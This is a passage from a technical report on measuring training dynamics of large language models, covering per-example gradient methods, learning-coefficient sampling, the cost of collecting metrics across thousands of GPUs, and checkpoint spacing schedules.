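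Per-example gradients also take a lot of memory, since each one is as large as the model. In the small test network, the weights took up 3.4 MB, but the gradients for a batch of 128 images took up 437 MB. Cockpit reduced this to 288 MB by summarising each layer's gradients during the backward pass and then discarding them. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the gradient from one Beam training sequence would take up 1.0 TB, and the gradients for a batch of 3,072 sequences would take up 3.1 PB.

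### Per-example gradients in factored form

Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a weight matrix. For token $t$, let $a_t$ be the layer's input activation and $\delta_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient of the weight matrix $W$ from one example is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W}=\sum_t \delta_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

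Each term is an outer product, a matrix made by multiplying every entry of $\delta_t$ by every entry of $a_t$. The backward pass already uses both vectors. Ordinary training code sums these terms over all examples at once, so keeping a separate sum for each example takes more memory but no more multiplications.

Many indicators need only the dot product of two gradients, which measures whether two examples push the weights in similar directions. A program can compute it without building either matrix:

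$$\Big\langle \sum_t \delta_t a_t^{\top},\ \sum_s \delta'_s a_s'^{\top}\Big\rangle=\sum_{t,s}(\delta_t\cdot\delta'_s)(a_t\cdot a'_s)$$

As a small example, take two one-token examples. One has $a=(1,2)$ and $\delta=(3,1)$, and the other has $a'=(2,0)$ and $\delta'=(1,-1)$. Their gradient matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&6\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

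Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives $6+0-2+0=4$. The factored calculation gets the same result, $(3-1)\times 2=4$, using only the vectors. For a layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs, each token's two vectors together contain 10,240 numbers, while the matrix contains about 26 million.

The memory saving shrinks as texts get longer, because the formula compares every token of one example with every token of the other. For sequences of $T$ tokens and a $d_1\times d_2$ weight matrix, the formula saves memory only if $2T^2<d_1d_2$. With a 5,120-by-5,120 matrix, that limits $T$ to about 3,600. Beam's pretraining sequences had 16,384 tokens, so for a layer of that size, building the gradient matrices one layer at a time would take less memory.

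### Scoring training examples as the model learns

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, used these dot products to estimate how much each training example helps the model on a chosen validation text. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a result among contributors by averaging what each one adds to every possible group of the others. Earlier applications to training data required retraining the model on many subsets. Within a single small step, however, the effects of the examples nearly add up, so no retraining is needed. Under plain gradient descent, the amount by which example $z$ lowers the validation loss at step $t$ is approximately

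$$\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z_{\text{val}})\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size. Their program adds the validation text to the training batch and runs a single backward pass. It takes all the dot products from that pass, then reuses the saved vectors to form the ordinary gradient without the validation text, so the model never trains on it.

This method ran at close to normal training speed in tests with GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on one A100 GPU. A more accurate version that also accounts for interactions between examples needed a second backward pass and ran about half as fast. Both were more than 30 times faster than computing each example's gradient separately.

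The scores can also serve as a developmental indicator. For a mathematical validation text, the contributions of different kinds of training data changed rapidly at the start and then settled. General web pages helped in the first few steps, soon became harmful, and later had almost no effect. Scores computed only from the final model would not show these changes.

Wang and colleagues name two main limitations. The validation text has to be available before training starts, and the formula assumes plain gradient descent, although they trained GPT-2 with AdamW. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed the second limitation in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*. Adam's divisor depends on the current gradient, which breaks the simple factored form, so they replaced the division with a linear approximation based on the previous step's running average.

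Their version processed 87.85 examples per second, compared with 92.41 for ordinary training, an overhead of 5.2%. The direct method processed 25.58 per second and used two and a half times as much memory. These tests also used GPT-2 small on a single A100.

How much the correction improves the scores depends on the comparison. When Ding and colleagues estimated the value of the same examples by retraining with plain gradient descent and with Adam, the two sets of values correlated at only 0.06. The more relevant test for monitoring an Adam run is how well a formula predicts the effects of Adam's own updates. The older formula scored 0.84 on that test and the new one scored more than 0.99, so the older formula is usable but noticeably less accurate.

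### Storing gradients for later questions

Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, avoids the need to choose validation texts in advance by storing a compressed version of each example's gradient. Small random matrices $P$ and $Q$ shorten the two vectors before the program combines them:

$$\sum_t (P\delta_t)(Qa_t)^{\top}$$

On average, the dot product of two such sketches equals the dot product of the full gradients. A researcher can later compute the gradient for a new text, compress it in the same way, and compare it with the stored sketches. Traceprop also collects statistics for K-FAC during the same backward pass. K-FAC approximately corrects for the curvature of the loss, which makes the comparisons more accurate.

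Nautiyal tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, and compared it with LogIX, an existing tool for the same purpose. The tests used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

| Method | Overhead, Pythia-1B | Overhead, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Traceprop | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| LogIX, single pass | 10.7% | 27.0% |
| LogIX, with a separate pass for curvature | 147.9% | Not measured |

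A separate pass takes a lot of compute because it repeats the forward and backward computation for every training example. Nautiyal also timed a simpler version of Traceprop that covers only the model's last block and omits the curvature correction. On Pythia-1B, extracting the gradients in a separate pass after training took 242 times as long as logging them with this version during training.

The simpler version stores about 2 KB per example. At that rate, sketches for all roughly 1.45 billion sequences in Beam's pretraining would take about 3 TB, less than half of one full checkpoint. But whether the method works in pretraining is unknown. With LoRA, the program tracks only small matrices, while pretraining changes every weight.

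The overhead figures also come from a single A100 GPU, with batches of eight short texts. The 1B test used 32-bit numbers and the 6.9B test used 16-bit numbers, so the rise from 2.6% to 11.3% can't be attributed to model size alone. At 6.9B, the logging step took about 45 milliseconds of CPU time but only 14 of GPU time, because the CPU had to launch hundreds of small operations. Merging some of them made the logging step faster in isolation but barely changed the total, and Nautiyal doesn't explain the increase. A test on two GPUs showed no measurable slowdown, but it used GPT-2 and only the simpler version.

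Evidence that the stored gradients are useful is also limited. On a small transformer, Traceprop matched LogIX at predicting how the model would change after retraining on different subsets of the data. On a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, no method's results could be distinguished from noise. In a search for mislabelled examples, the uncorrected gradient scores did exactly as well as the gradient norm alone, and the corrected scores did slightly worse. In a search for examples that planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), comparing the model's activations worked better than any gradient method.

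### The local learning coefficient

Some indicators require far more computation than the training step can supply. One is the local learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss surface is around the current weights, meaning how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) defines it through the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, that volume shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient.

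If the data determine all $d$ parameters of a model, the coefficient $\lambda$ is $d/2$. It is lower if the weights can move in some directions without changing the loss. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and the loss is $(u+v)^2$. Raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the data determine only their sum, and $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1. Researchers track the coefficient over training because its changes have marked stages of learning in small transformers.

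No one can measure the volume directly in a space with billions of dimensions, so researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. Starting from the saved weights $w^*$, the sampler takes a gradient step on a small batch, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back slightly towards $w^*$. It repeats this many times and averages the loss $L(w)$ along the way. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\big)$$

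where $n\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. In a highly degenerate region the noise does little damage, so the average loss stays close to $L(w^*)$ and the estimate is low.

Every sampling step needs its own forward and backward pass. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used 20 chains of 200 steps, or 4,000 passes, for each checkpoint of a two-layer language model. All the checkpoints together took about 200 hours on one A100. Using fewer chains later cut this to about 2 hours per training run on a TPU. In *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026), Shirodkar and Narayanan used 4,400 passes per checkpoint and wrote that 10,000 to a million are usually recommended. On Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues sampled one component at a time, such as a single attention head, instead of the whole model.

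The largest models studied this way so far have several billion parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) used estimates of the coefficient for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applied the same kind of sampling to a 9-billion-parameter model for a related measure. There are few records of how much compute this work used. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used 40 H200 GPUs at once for similar measurements on a 1.4-billion-parameter model but did not log GPU-hours.

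For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the $6ND$ rule gives a rough estimate of $3\times10^{18}$ operations for 4,400 passes, if each batch contains eight sequences of 2,048 tokens. At the speed each GPU reached in Beam's pretraining, that is about 2 GPU-hours per checkpoint. The recommended 10,000 to a million passes would take about 5 to 490 GPU-hours.

Sampling at full batch size during Beam's pretraining would stop the run for 3.7 hours, with 4,400 passes at 3 seconds each. With eight sequences per batch, those passes would require only as much arithmetic as 11 or 12 training steps. But the passes within a chain have to run one after another, and eight sequences would leave most of the 6,144 GPUs idle. Since the estimate needs only the weights, a small group of other GPUs could run these smaller passes from a saved checkpoint in roughly 60 GPU-hours while training continued. Several groups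 could process different checkpoints at the same time.

Memory is another reason to sample offline. The sampler changes the weights, so a training job would have to save a copy of them first and restore it afterwards. *Timaeus in 2024*, a review of the year by a research group that develops these methods, notes that sampling needs more memory than training. Its rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample from it, but the two may not fit on the same GPUs at once.

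The sampler also needs tuning. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) found that the right step size varies between models and between regions of the same model's weight space, and that poor settings may give poor estimates. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tested a grid of settings on a few runs and checkpoints, then looked for a range in which the estimate stopped depending on the step size. With saved weights, researchers can repeat this search until they find such a range.

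Even the standard method is in doubt for large models. Ji and colleagues found that on Pythia-1B the usual settings let the sampler move each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the region around the checkpoint. Pulling the weights back hard enough to preserve the predictions made the result depend almost entirely on the strength of the pull. A team that had computed the coefficient during training with the usual settings would have spent compute on estimates that are now hard to interpret. If it had also saved the weights, it could try a better method.

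Indicators that take less compute might eventually run during training. Ji and colleagues also measured the Fisher trace, which describes how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in its weights and doesn't require sampling. Across 154 checkpoints, they compared changes in each component's Fisher trace with changes in how much the model relied on that component to match brackets. The median correlation was 0.51, although much of this came from a trend shared by the whole model. Shirodkar and Narayanan propose an indicator that needs only one forward pass and a matrix decomposition of one layer's activations. It ranked small models with known coefficients almost correctly, but so did a crude measure of model size. Their only transformer test used networks trained on modular addition.

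## Collecting indicators across thousands of GPUs

An indicator that needs almost no arithmetic, such as the gradient norm, can still slow a large run, because a collective operation has to combine partial results from all the GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the usual approach, which runs a separate collective for every metric. On Beam's 6,144 GPUs, this took about 15 seconds per measured step, five times as long as the training step.

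### Why small messages are slow

An all-reduce takes roughly

$$T \approx r\alpha + \frac{2M}{W}$$

where $r$ is the number of message rounds that have to follow one another, $\alpha$ is the delay of each round, $M$ is the size of the data in bytes, and $W$ is the bandwidth of each GPU's connection. The 2 is there because each GPU sends about $M$ bytes on average while the GPUs form the total and about $M$ more while they distribute it, as *The Life of a Token* (2026) calculates. With large data such as gradients, the second term dominates and the collective is bandwidth-bound. With a single number, the first term dominates and the collective is latency-bound.

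The number of rounds depends on how the GPUs pass data. In a ring, each GPU exchanges data only with its neighbours, so an all-reduce over $p$ GPUs takes $2(p-1)$ rounds, or 12,286 for Beam. In a tree, GPUs add their values in pairs, then add the pairs' totals, and so on until one GPU has the full total and sends it back down the tree. That takes about $2\log_2 p$ rounds, or 25 for Beam. NVIDIA's *Massively Scale Your Deep Learning Training with NCCL 2.4* introduced trees to NCCL, the company's communication library, because the latency of rings had prevented jobs from scaling beyond hundreds of GPUs. Measurements in *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) confirm that trees are faster for small messages and rings for large ones.

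Suppose each round takes 10 microseconds and each connection carries 25 GB per second. With a tree, an all-reduce of one 4-byte number over 6,144 GPUs takes about 0.25 milliseconds, of which moving the bytes takes less than a nanosecond. Running 10,000 of these all-reduces one after another takes 2.5 seconds. A single all-reduce of all 10,000 numbers, packed into one 40 KB message, takes only about 3 microseconds longer than an all-reduce of one number. Engineers also pack gradients together this way. *Accelerating Collective Communication in Data Parallel Training across Deep Learning Frameworks* reports that grouping collectives, together with caching the instructions that coordinate them, doubled performance on 6,000 GPUs.

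The delay per round grows with distance. In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) measured 11 microseconds for a small all-reduce over four closely linked GPUs with NCCL's ring, and cut this to 2.37 microseconds by removing points where the GPUs waited for one another. In *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025) report that on a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs, latency was 7 times as high between racks as within one rack, 15 times as high between larger zones of a data centre, and 30 times as high between buildings.

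Some indicators, such as an exact median, also need a slower kind of collective. GPUs can combine sums and maxima step by step, but they can't compute a group's median from the medians of its parts, so they generally have to gather the individual values. *The Big Send-off* (2025) found that NCCL long supported only a ring algorithm for gathering, which takes time proportional to the number of GPUs. NVIDIA has since added a faster algorithm.

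### Waiting for the slowest GPU

The formula assumes that every GPU is ready at the same moment. In practice, a collective can't finish until the last GPU has joined it. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Alibaba Cloud uses to diagnose slow training jobs. On one job with 3,400 GPUs, three random workers (the training processes, one per GPU) spent between a quarter and a third of their time on a memory operation, and the other 3,397 had to wait for them. In another job, workers paused at different times for garbage collection (clearing unused memory). Making them all do it together every 200 steps removed the repeated waiting. Reflection did the same for Beam every 50 steps.

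Such pauses matter more as a job grows. If each of $p$ workers has a small chance $q$ of pausing during a step, and the pauses are independent, then the share of steps with at least one pause is

$$1-(1-q)^p$$

For $q$ = 1 in 10,000, this is 0.6% with 64 workers and 46% with 6,144. Training already makes the GPUs wait for one another when they combine gradients, and each extra collective for an indicator adds another point where one slow worker can delay the others.

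Reading a value can cause a delay even without a collective. The CPU normally queues work for the GPU well ahead of time. If the program prints a number or uses it to make a decision, the CPU must wait for the GPU to compute it, and the GPU may run out of queued work. Traceprop, the gradient-logging method, avoids this by collecting its sketches in GPU memory and copying them to the CPU once, at the end of the run.

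### Step 3.5 Flash

StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 196 billion weights on 4,096 GPUs. StepFun wanted detailed metrics, including gradient norms and the distribution of tokens across experts in every microbatch. The job produced nearly 6 million messages per training step, or about 1,460 per GPU. Combining them inside the training loop would have added several seconds to each step, doubling its length.

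StepFun built a separate metrics server instead. Each worker sends its numbers to the server and continues training without waiting for a reply. The server holds the numbers until every worker has signalled the end of the step, then combines them and writes the results to a database. This cut the overhead to about 100 milliseconds per step, or a few percent at most, since a step took several seconds.

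StepFun found that in the deepest layers, the outputs of one or two experts grew rapidly while the median expert stayed stable and the training loss hardly changed. It detected the problem from the ratio of the largest expert output to the median. StepFun also found that an expert could stop contributing, with activations close to zero, while the router still sent it a normal share of tokens. A team that logged only the loss and the routing statistics would have missed both changes.

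### Beam

Reflection kept the collectives but ran far fewer of them. Each metric in its system has a description of its shape, how to combine it (as a sum or a maximum, for example) and which GPUs hold parts of it. The software packs values from many layers and microbatches into long buffers and runs one all-reduce for each group of GPUs. This reduced the overhead from about 15 seconds to about 1 second per measured step. Reflection does not break down the remaining second, which is much longer than the simple formula predicts for a few small messages. It may include packing the data and waiting for slow workers.

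If a measurement adds $c$ seconds and the team takes one every $k$ steps, the average cost per step is $c/k$ seconds. Dividing by the normal step time $t$ gives the overhead:

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{c}{k\,t}$$

The table applies this to both systems.

| Method | Added time per measured step | Steps between measurements | Average added time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, one collective per metric | 15 s | 100 | 0.15 s |
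| Beam, packed collectives | 1 s | 10 | 0.10 s |
| Step 3.5 Flash, metrics server | 0.1 s | 1 | 0.10 s |

With steps of about 3 seconds, Beam's older method would add 5% to training time, or roughly 20 hours over the whole of pretraining. The packed method would add about 3%, or roughly 13 hours, and produce ten times as many measurements. Even with the packed method, measuring at every step would add about 33%. StepFun measured every step with the same average overhead as Beam's packed method, but the comparison is only approximate because the two teams collected different metrics on different hardware.

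A hundred steps of Beam's pretraining covered 5 billion tokens, so measurements 100 steps apart could fall before and after a change as short as the formation of induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' models. Measuring every 10 steps would place about five measurements within that change. Reflection also needed metrics within a minute to alert engineers on call, so measuring every 100 steps, which took five minutes, would have been too slow. Ten steps took 30 seconds.

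### Full traces and reduced summaries

Packing helps when each GPU produces a modest amount of data. A profiler, which records every operation a program runs and how long it takes, produces far more. Guan and colleagues put the output at about 100 MB per second for each worker, or about 1 TB per second for a job with 10,000 GPUs. At that rate, the 2,252 TB storage system of the Solar Open cluster would fill in under 40 minutes.

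EROICA avoids moving this data by having each worker summarize its own recording. It starts profiling only when training slows down, for example when the average time of the last 50 steps is more than 5% above the recent best, and then records all workers for 20 seconds. Each worker reduces its recording from about 3 GB to about 30 KB by keeping three numbers for every function in the program: the share of time that the function held up training, the average use of the relevant hardware, and how much that use varied. The summaries from 10,000 workers take up 300 MB, which a single processor core can search for workers that behave differently from the rest.

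In tests on two jobs with more than 3,000 GPUs each, recording for 20 seconds did not slow training, but writing out the data then stopped it for about 20 seconds. A pause that long is acceptable for an occasional diagnosis but not for an indicator that a team wants every few steps. EROICA also measures how fast the program runs, not what the model has learned. The lesson for developmental indicators is to reduce large quantities, such as activations, on the GPU that holds them and send only the result.

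*A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026) compares the two kinds of record on the same jobs. Recording only the timing and description of each communication added less than 4% to training time, for models of up to 1.5 billion weights on 8 to 64 GPUs. Recording the transferred data as well added more time, and the extra time grew with the size of the model.

Recording a summary continuously can add very little time to training. *StageFrontier* (Yoon, Chen and Kallioniemi, 2026) records how long each worker spends on six stages of every step, such as loading data and the backward pass. The workers store these times locally and send them to one worker at the end of a window of many steps. In tests with 8 to 128 workers and windows of 400 steps, the upper confidence limit on the overhead never exceeded 0.2%. On 32 workers, StageFrontier's record took up 0.11 MB, while PyTorch's profiler wrote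 15.81 GB and lengthened each step by 36.6%. Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's profiler, lengthened steps by 50.3%.

Yoon and colleagues tested no more than 128 workers. The data would still be manageable on a larger job, since six 8-byte numbers per step from each of 6,144 workers come to about 29 MB per 100 steps. But the overhead might not stay below 0.2%, because slow workers and network congestion become more common at that scale.

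In one of their cases, a team's own logging code slowed a computer-vision job. The stage that included logging had a median time of about 2 milliseconds, or 0.13% of a typical step, so it would have looked negligible on an ordinary dashboard. But every tenth step the program also logged images, which took up to 7.17 seconds, and the stage accounted for 24% of the total training time that Yoon and colleagues measured. Teams that measure every $k$ steps should therefore judge the slowdown by the average step time, because the median does not reflect the steps on which they measure.

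### Risks to the run itself

Measurement code can also make a job fail, for example by using up the little GPU memory that a large model leaves free. Every group of GPUs that communicates through NCCL needs its own buffers, even if it only exchanges small messages. In early experiments for Meta's Llama 4 models, Si and colleagues found that NCCL used about 10 GB on each GPU, an eighth of an H100's memory, for somewhat more than ten groups, so an additional group for indicators could take up to about 1 GB. *CCL-D* (2026) describes a tool for diagnosing slow and stuck jobs. The tool avoids this problem by keeping most of its measurements in the machine's main memory and processing them on the CPU, which usually has spare capacity during training.

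Measurements that run on the GPU compete with training for its processing units. Reflection found that a normalisation routine in its model used so many of these units that NCCL couldn't transfer data at the same time. Replacing the routine cut the time per step by 10%. An indicator that does heavy work on the GPU during communication could cause the same problem. PyTorch's profiler also left code in the training program that could slow GPU work after profiling had ended, so EROICA explicitly removes that code.

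A hang is more serious. All workers in a group have to call the same collectives in the same order, or those that made a call will wait indefinitely for the others. In one case that Guan and colleagues investigated, a robotics model on 128 GPUs stopped training because of a debugging statement that printed the first entry of an array split across GPUs. Reading that entry started a collective to assemble the array, which wasn't obvious from the code, and not all workers ran the line. An AI coding tool found and fixed the bug once the engineers gave it EROICA's output.

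Recovering from a hang takes a long time on a large run. After a failure in Beam's pretraining, the median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, and the job typically needed another 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed. Reflection estimates the total at about an hour per restart. By that estimate, recovering from 13 hangs would take as much time as collecting all of Beam's packed metrics throughout pretraining.

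Measurement can also change the training results slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In the 16-bit format that Beam's weights use, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. An indicator can change the order if it causes the software to choose a different routine for the same calculation. It can also change the run by drawing random numbers from the sequence that training uses, or by running probe texts through a mixture-of-experts model whose software counts those tokens when it balances the experts. These small differences rarely make a model worse, but they prevent an exact comparison with a run that didn't include the measurement.

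### Isolation and small-scale tests

Moving work out of the training process removes several of these risks. If StepFun's server is slow, workers can still start the next step. Yoon and colleagues use a separate communication group for their measurements. If a transfer fails or takes too long, the software marks the data as incomplete and training continues. Reflection's checkpointing service similarly isolates storage failures from training.

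Even when a separate process handles the indicators, code inside the training process still has to read the activations or gradients before they are discarded, and an error there can stop the job. If data arrives faster than the separate process can handle it, the backlog will fill that process's memory. StepFun reports that its server kept pace with the job, but Yoon and colleagues say they have not yet tested such backlogs over long runs.

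Before using the full cluster, Reflection ran the final software and settings on fewer GPUs and compared the loss, step time and peak memory with the values it expected. When it moved between clusters, it also plotted the difference in loss at each step and tested whether the average difference was zero. A team could run the same comparison with its indicators switched on and off. Even a test on two GPUs can catch a collective operation that only one worker calls, if the test runs the faulty line.

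Small tests are much less reliable for estimating overhead. At 11 microseconds each, 1,500 separate collectives on four GPUs take less than 20 milliseconds, so a tester would reasonably ignore them. On thousands of GPUs, the same code needs more rounds of communication, has longer delays between racks, and must wait for more slow workers. Profiling one machine in a large job is not enough either. The customer did this in a job with 3,072 GPUs and found none of the three problems that EROICA later identified, because in most cases they affected a few random workers at a time.

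Some failures appear only at very large scale. Si and colleagues report that setting up communication takes tens of seconds on fewer than 1,000 GPUs, but took more than four minutes on 96,000 GPUs with standard NCCL. Above about 64,000 workers, simultaneous connections overflowed a queue, and the system dropped some connections without an error message. A central metrics server that accepts a connection from every worker could hit a similar limit.

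Measuring the overhead reliably therefore requires a short test on the full cluster. Yoon and colleagues used a suitable design on eight workers, training normally, then adding an artificial delay of 120 milliseconds, and then removing it. The median step time rose from 208 to 294 milliseconds and returned to 208, which makes it unlikely that an unrelated change caused the slowdown. A team can switch its indicators on and off in the same way at the start of a run. On Beam, three stretches of 100 steps would take about 15 minutes plus the measurement time.

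## How often to record, and when to save more

Measuring half as often halves the average overhead, so overhead limits how often a team can record. The team needs to record more often if the changes it wants to study are brief.

### The chance of catching a short change

Suppose a change lasts $w$ steps and a team samples the run every $D$ steps. If $w$ is smaller than $D$ and the change is equally likely to start anywhere between two samples, the probability that a sample falls inside it is

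$$P=\frac{w}{D}$$

With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the chance that one falls during a 50-step change is 5%. Saving every 250 steps, as Reflection did for Beam, raises this to 20%.

Missing a change matters most when the change is temporary, because no later checkpoint shows it. Induction heads persist once they have formed, so the first checkpoint that contains them places their onset within the preceding $D$ steps. The team still loses the course of the transition and its order relative to other changes. If two lasting changes begin $d$ steps apart, with $d$ smaller than $D$, a checkpoint falls between them with probability $d/D$. If none does, they seem to begin together, a problem Olsson and colleagues acknowledged with their 15 snapshots.

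The training program can compute an indicator at every step and log a summary, such as the maximum, mean or histogram, once per interval. Suppose an indicator normally stays at 1 but rises to 5 for 50 steps in a 1,000-step interval. A single sample taken at random from that interval has a 95% chance of being 1 and missing the rise. Over the whole interval, the maximum is 5, the mean is 1.2, and a histogram shows 50 readings near 5.

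Each summary loses some information. A mean of 1.2 could also come from a small increase over the whole interval, and a maximum of 5 could come from one bad batch. The histogram separates these cases, but the team has to choose the bins in advance. None of the summaries shows when the change happened within the interval, although the program can store the step number of the maximum.

Summaries also require the indicator at every step, so they suit the gradient norm much better than the curvature of the loss. The GPUs don't have to combine their partial sums at every step, because each can store them for 100 steps and then combine them all in one packed collective. Checkpoints can't be summarized in the same way, because averaging the weights over 1,000 steps gives a model that never existed during training, and researchers can't recover the individual models from it.

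### Linear and logarithmic spacing

Linear spacing keeps the same number of steps between checkpoints. Logarithmic spacing multiplies the step number by a constant factor each time, so the gaps grow as training proceeds. If the step number doubles each time, starting from step 1, the 18th checkpoint falls at step 131,072. Ten of the 18 fall within the first 512 steps, but the last two are 65,536 steps apart.

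The Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained for research of this kind, combine the two. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: one at step 0, ten at doublings from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 of these checkpoints to study the unembedding matrix, or readout, which is the last matrix in the network. It has one row per vocabulary token, and the model scores each token by taking the dot product of that token's row with the final hidden state, the activation vector just before the readout.

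The readout changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, which is 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. He and colleagues also tested whether broad categories of word meaning, such as nouns for animals, could be detected in the readout's rows. In Pythia-160M, all 35 categories became detectable by step 1,000, and 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. With linear spacing alone, the first checkpoint after initialisation would have come when these changes were largely over.

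Including early checkpoints also affected the analysis of later training. He et al. fitted one sparse dictionary to the readouts of all 32 checkpoints to break the readouts down into features and track each feature's strength over time. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then faded. When they fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share fell to 0.02%.

Even Pythia has few checkpoints where the readout changes fastest. Only two, at steps 512 and 1,000, fall inside the window, and the next is at step 2,000, so the end of the window is approximate. A smoother schedule would set the gap between checkpoints to a fixed share of the current step, up to a maximum of 1,000 steps. With a share of 20%, a 143,000-step run would need about 180 checkpoints, roughly 28 more than Pythia has, and about six would fall inside the window.

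Logarithmic spacing also limits how precisely a change can be timed. In four small training runs, He and colleagues tested what controls the timing of the readout. Each fourfold increase in its learning rate moved the median peak of its features one checkpoint earlier, from step 128 to 64 and then to 32. Halving the warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, produced no shift. But because the step count doubled between checkpoints, a shift from step 128 to step 100 would probably not have appeared in this measure.

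Late in training, sparser checkpoints may be enough to track gradual changes. He et al. tested this on eight Pythia-160M checkpoints, from step 10,000 onwards, that they had not used to fit their dictionary. A dictionary interpolated between neighbouring steps reconstructed the readouts at these checkpoints almost as well as the fitted dictionary did at the steps it was fitted on. In Pythia-1B, this worked at six of the eight steps. The other two were on either side of an anomaly at step 116,000. At step 113,000, interpolating the readout directly between saved steps explained only 36% of its variation. A purely logarithmic schedule would probably have skipped the anomaly.

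Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, give another reason not to assume smooth movement. They tested whether a model's movement over five Pythia checkpoints, each 1,000 steps apart, predicted its movement over the next five. The large weight matrices were mostly unpredictable, apart from small groups of weights that changed over time. In Pythia-70M, individual weights in these matrices even reversed direction more often than expected by chance for a period. A team therefore can't rely on extrapolating from saved checkpoints to fill a gap.

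### Public suites and their gaps

He and colleagues needed models with a fixed vocabulary, accessible readout weights and enough checkpoints around step 1,000. Besides Pythia, they used OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They selected five checkpoints from before step 1,000 of its main training stage (steps 150, 600, 700, 850 and 900), then one every 1,000 steps up to step 9,000, with later gaps of 63,000 steps or more. OLMo 2's readout changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1 to 3% of the way through that stage. This result is weaker than the one for Pythia, because randomly shifting the timing of the measurements gave a peak at least as strong 12% of the time.

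They rejected nine other public suites:

| Suite | Why He and colleagues did not use it |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, April 2024 | Fewer checkpoints before step 1,000 than OLMo 2 |
| OLMo 3 | No checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000 of the main stage |
| SmolLM3 | One checkpoint every 40,000 steps, or about 94.4 billion tokens |
| TinyLlama | First intermediate checkpoint at step 5,000, after 10 billion tokens |
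| OpenLLaMA previews | Few checkpoints, all after step 1,000 |
| Cerebras-GPT | No documented early schedule, and some versions need custom loading code |
| Tri | Wide gaps, and multilingual data that would need new controls |
| LLM360 Amber | Files numbered 0 to 359 instead of by training step |
| LLM360 Crystal | Separate training phases, custom loading code, and a mixture of code and text |

Seven of the nine had too few early checkpoints, wide gaps between checkpoints, or no documented early schedule. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form within a window of 2.5 billion tokens. A change of that length would have about a 2.6% chance of containing a SmolLM3 checkpoint. Amber's team could easily have avoided its problem by putting the step number in the file name.

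These gaps matter less for some questions. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when persona vectors appear in OLMo 3. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as evil or sycophancy. The researchers chose 17 pretraining checkpoints, with more of them early on, when they expected the vectors to emerge.

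At each checkpoint, the model continued stories about a character who had either the trait or its opposite. Another model judged whether the text was coherent and showed the intended trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues averaged the activations over the passages that passed, and subtracted the average for the opposite trait from that for the trait. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations on neutral prompts and measured whether the trait became stronger.

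This worked from about 0.22% of the way through pretraining. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints also changed the behaviour of the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the analysis on Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model with different training data, and found broadly the same pattern.

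They call the 0.22% figure conservative because their method requires coherent text. At earlier checkpoints, the model either wrote incoherently or didn't express the trait, so saving more checkpoints from this period would not have changed the estimated onset much. Finding an earlier onset would require an indicator that works on a model that can't yet write coherently.

### Mid-run checkpoints and shorter runs

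A checkpoint from 40 billion tokens into a long run differs from a model trained on only 40 billion tokens in total. Most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, and the loss usually falls as a result. The shorter run has been through that phase, while the long run is still at a high learning rate.

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by comparing checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens in a 160-billion-token run with models that had completed full schedules of 20 and 40 billion. All the models received the same fine-tuning before attempting maths problems.

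| Model | Average accuracy on language tasks | Easiest maths problems solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, full schedule | 46.43% | 17.85% |
| 20 billion tokens, mid-run | 46.07% | 11.44% |
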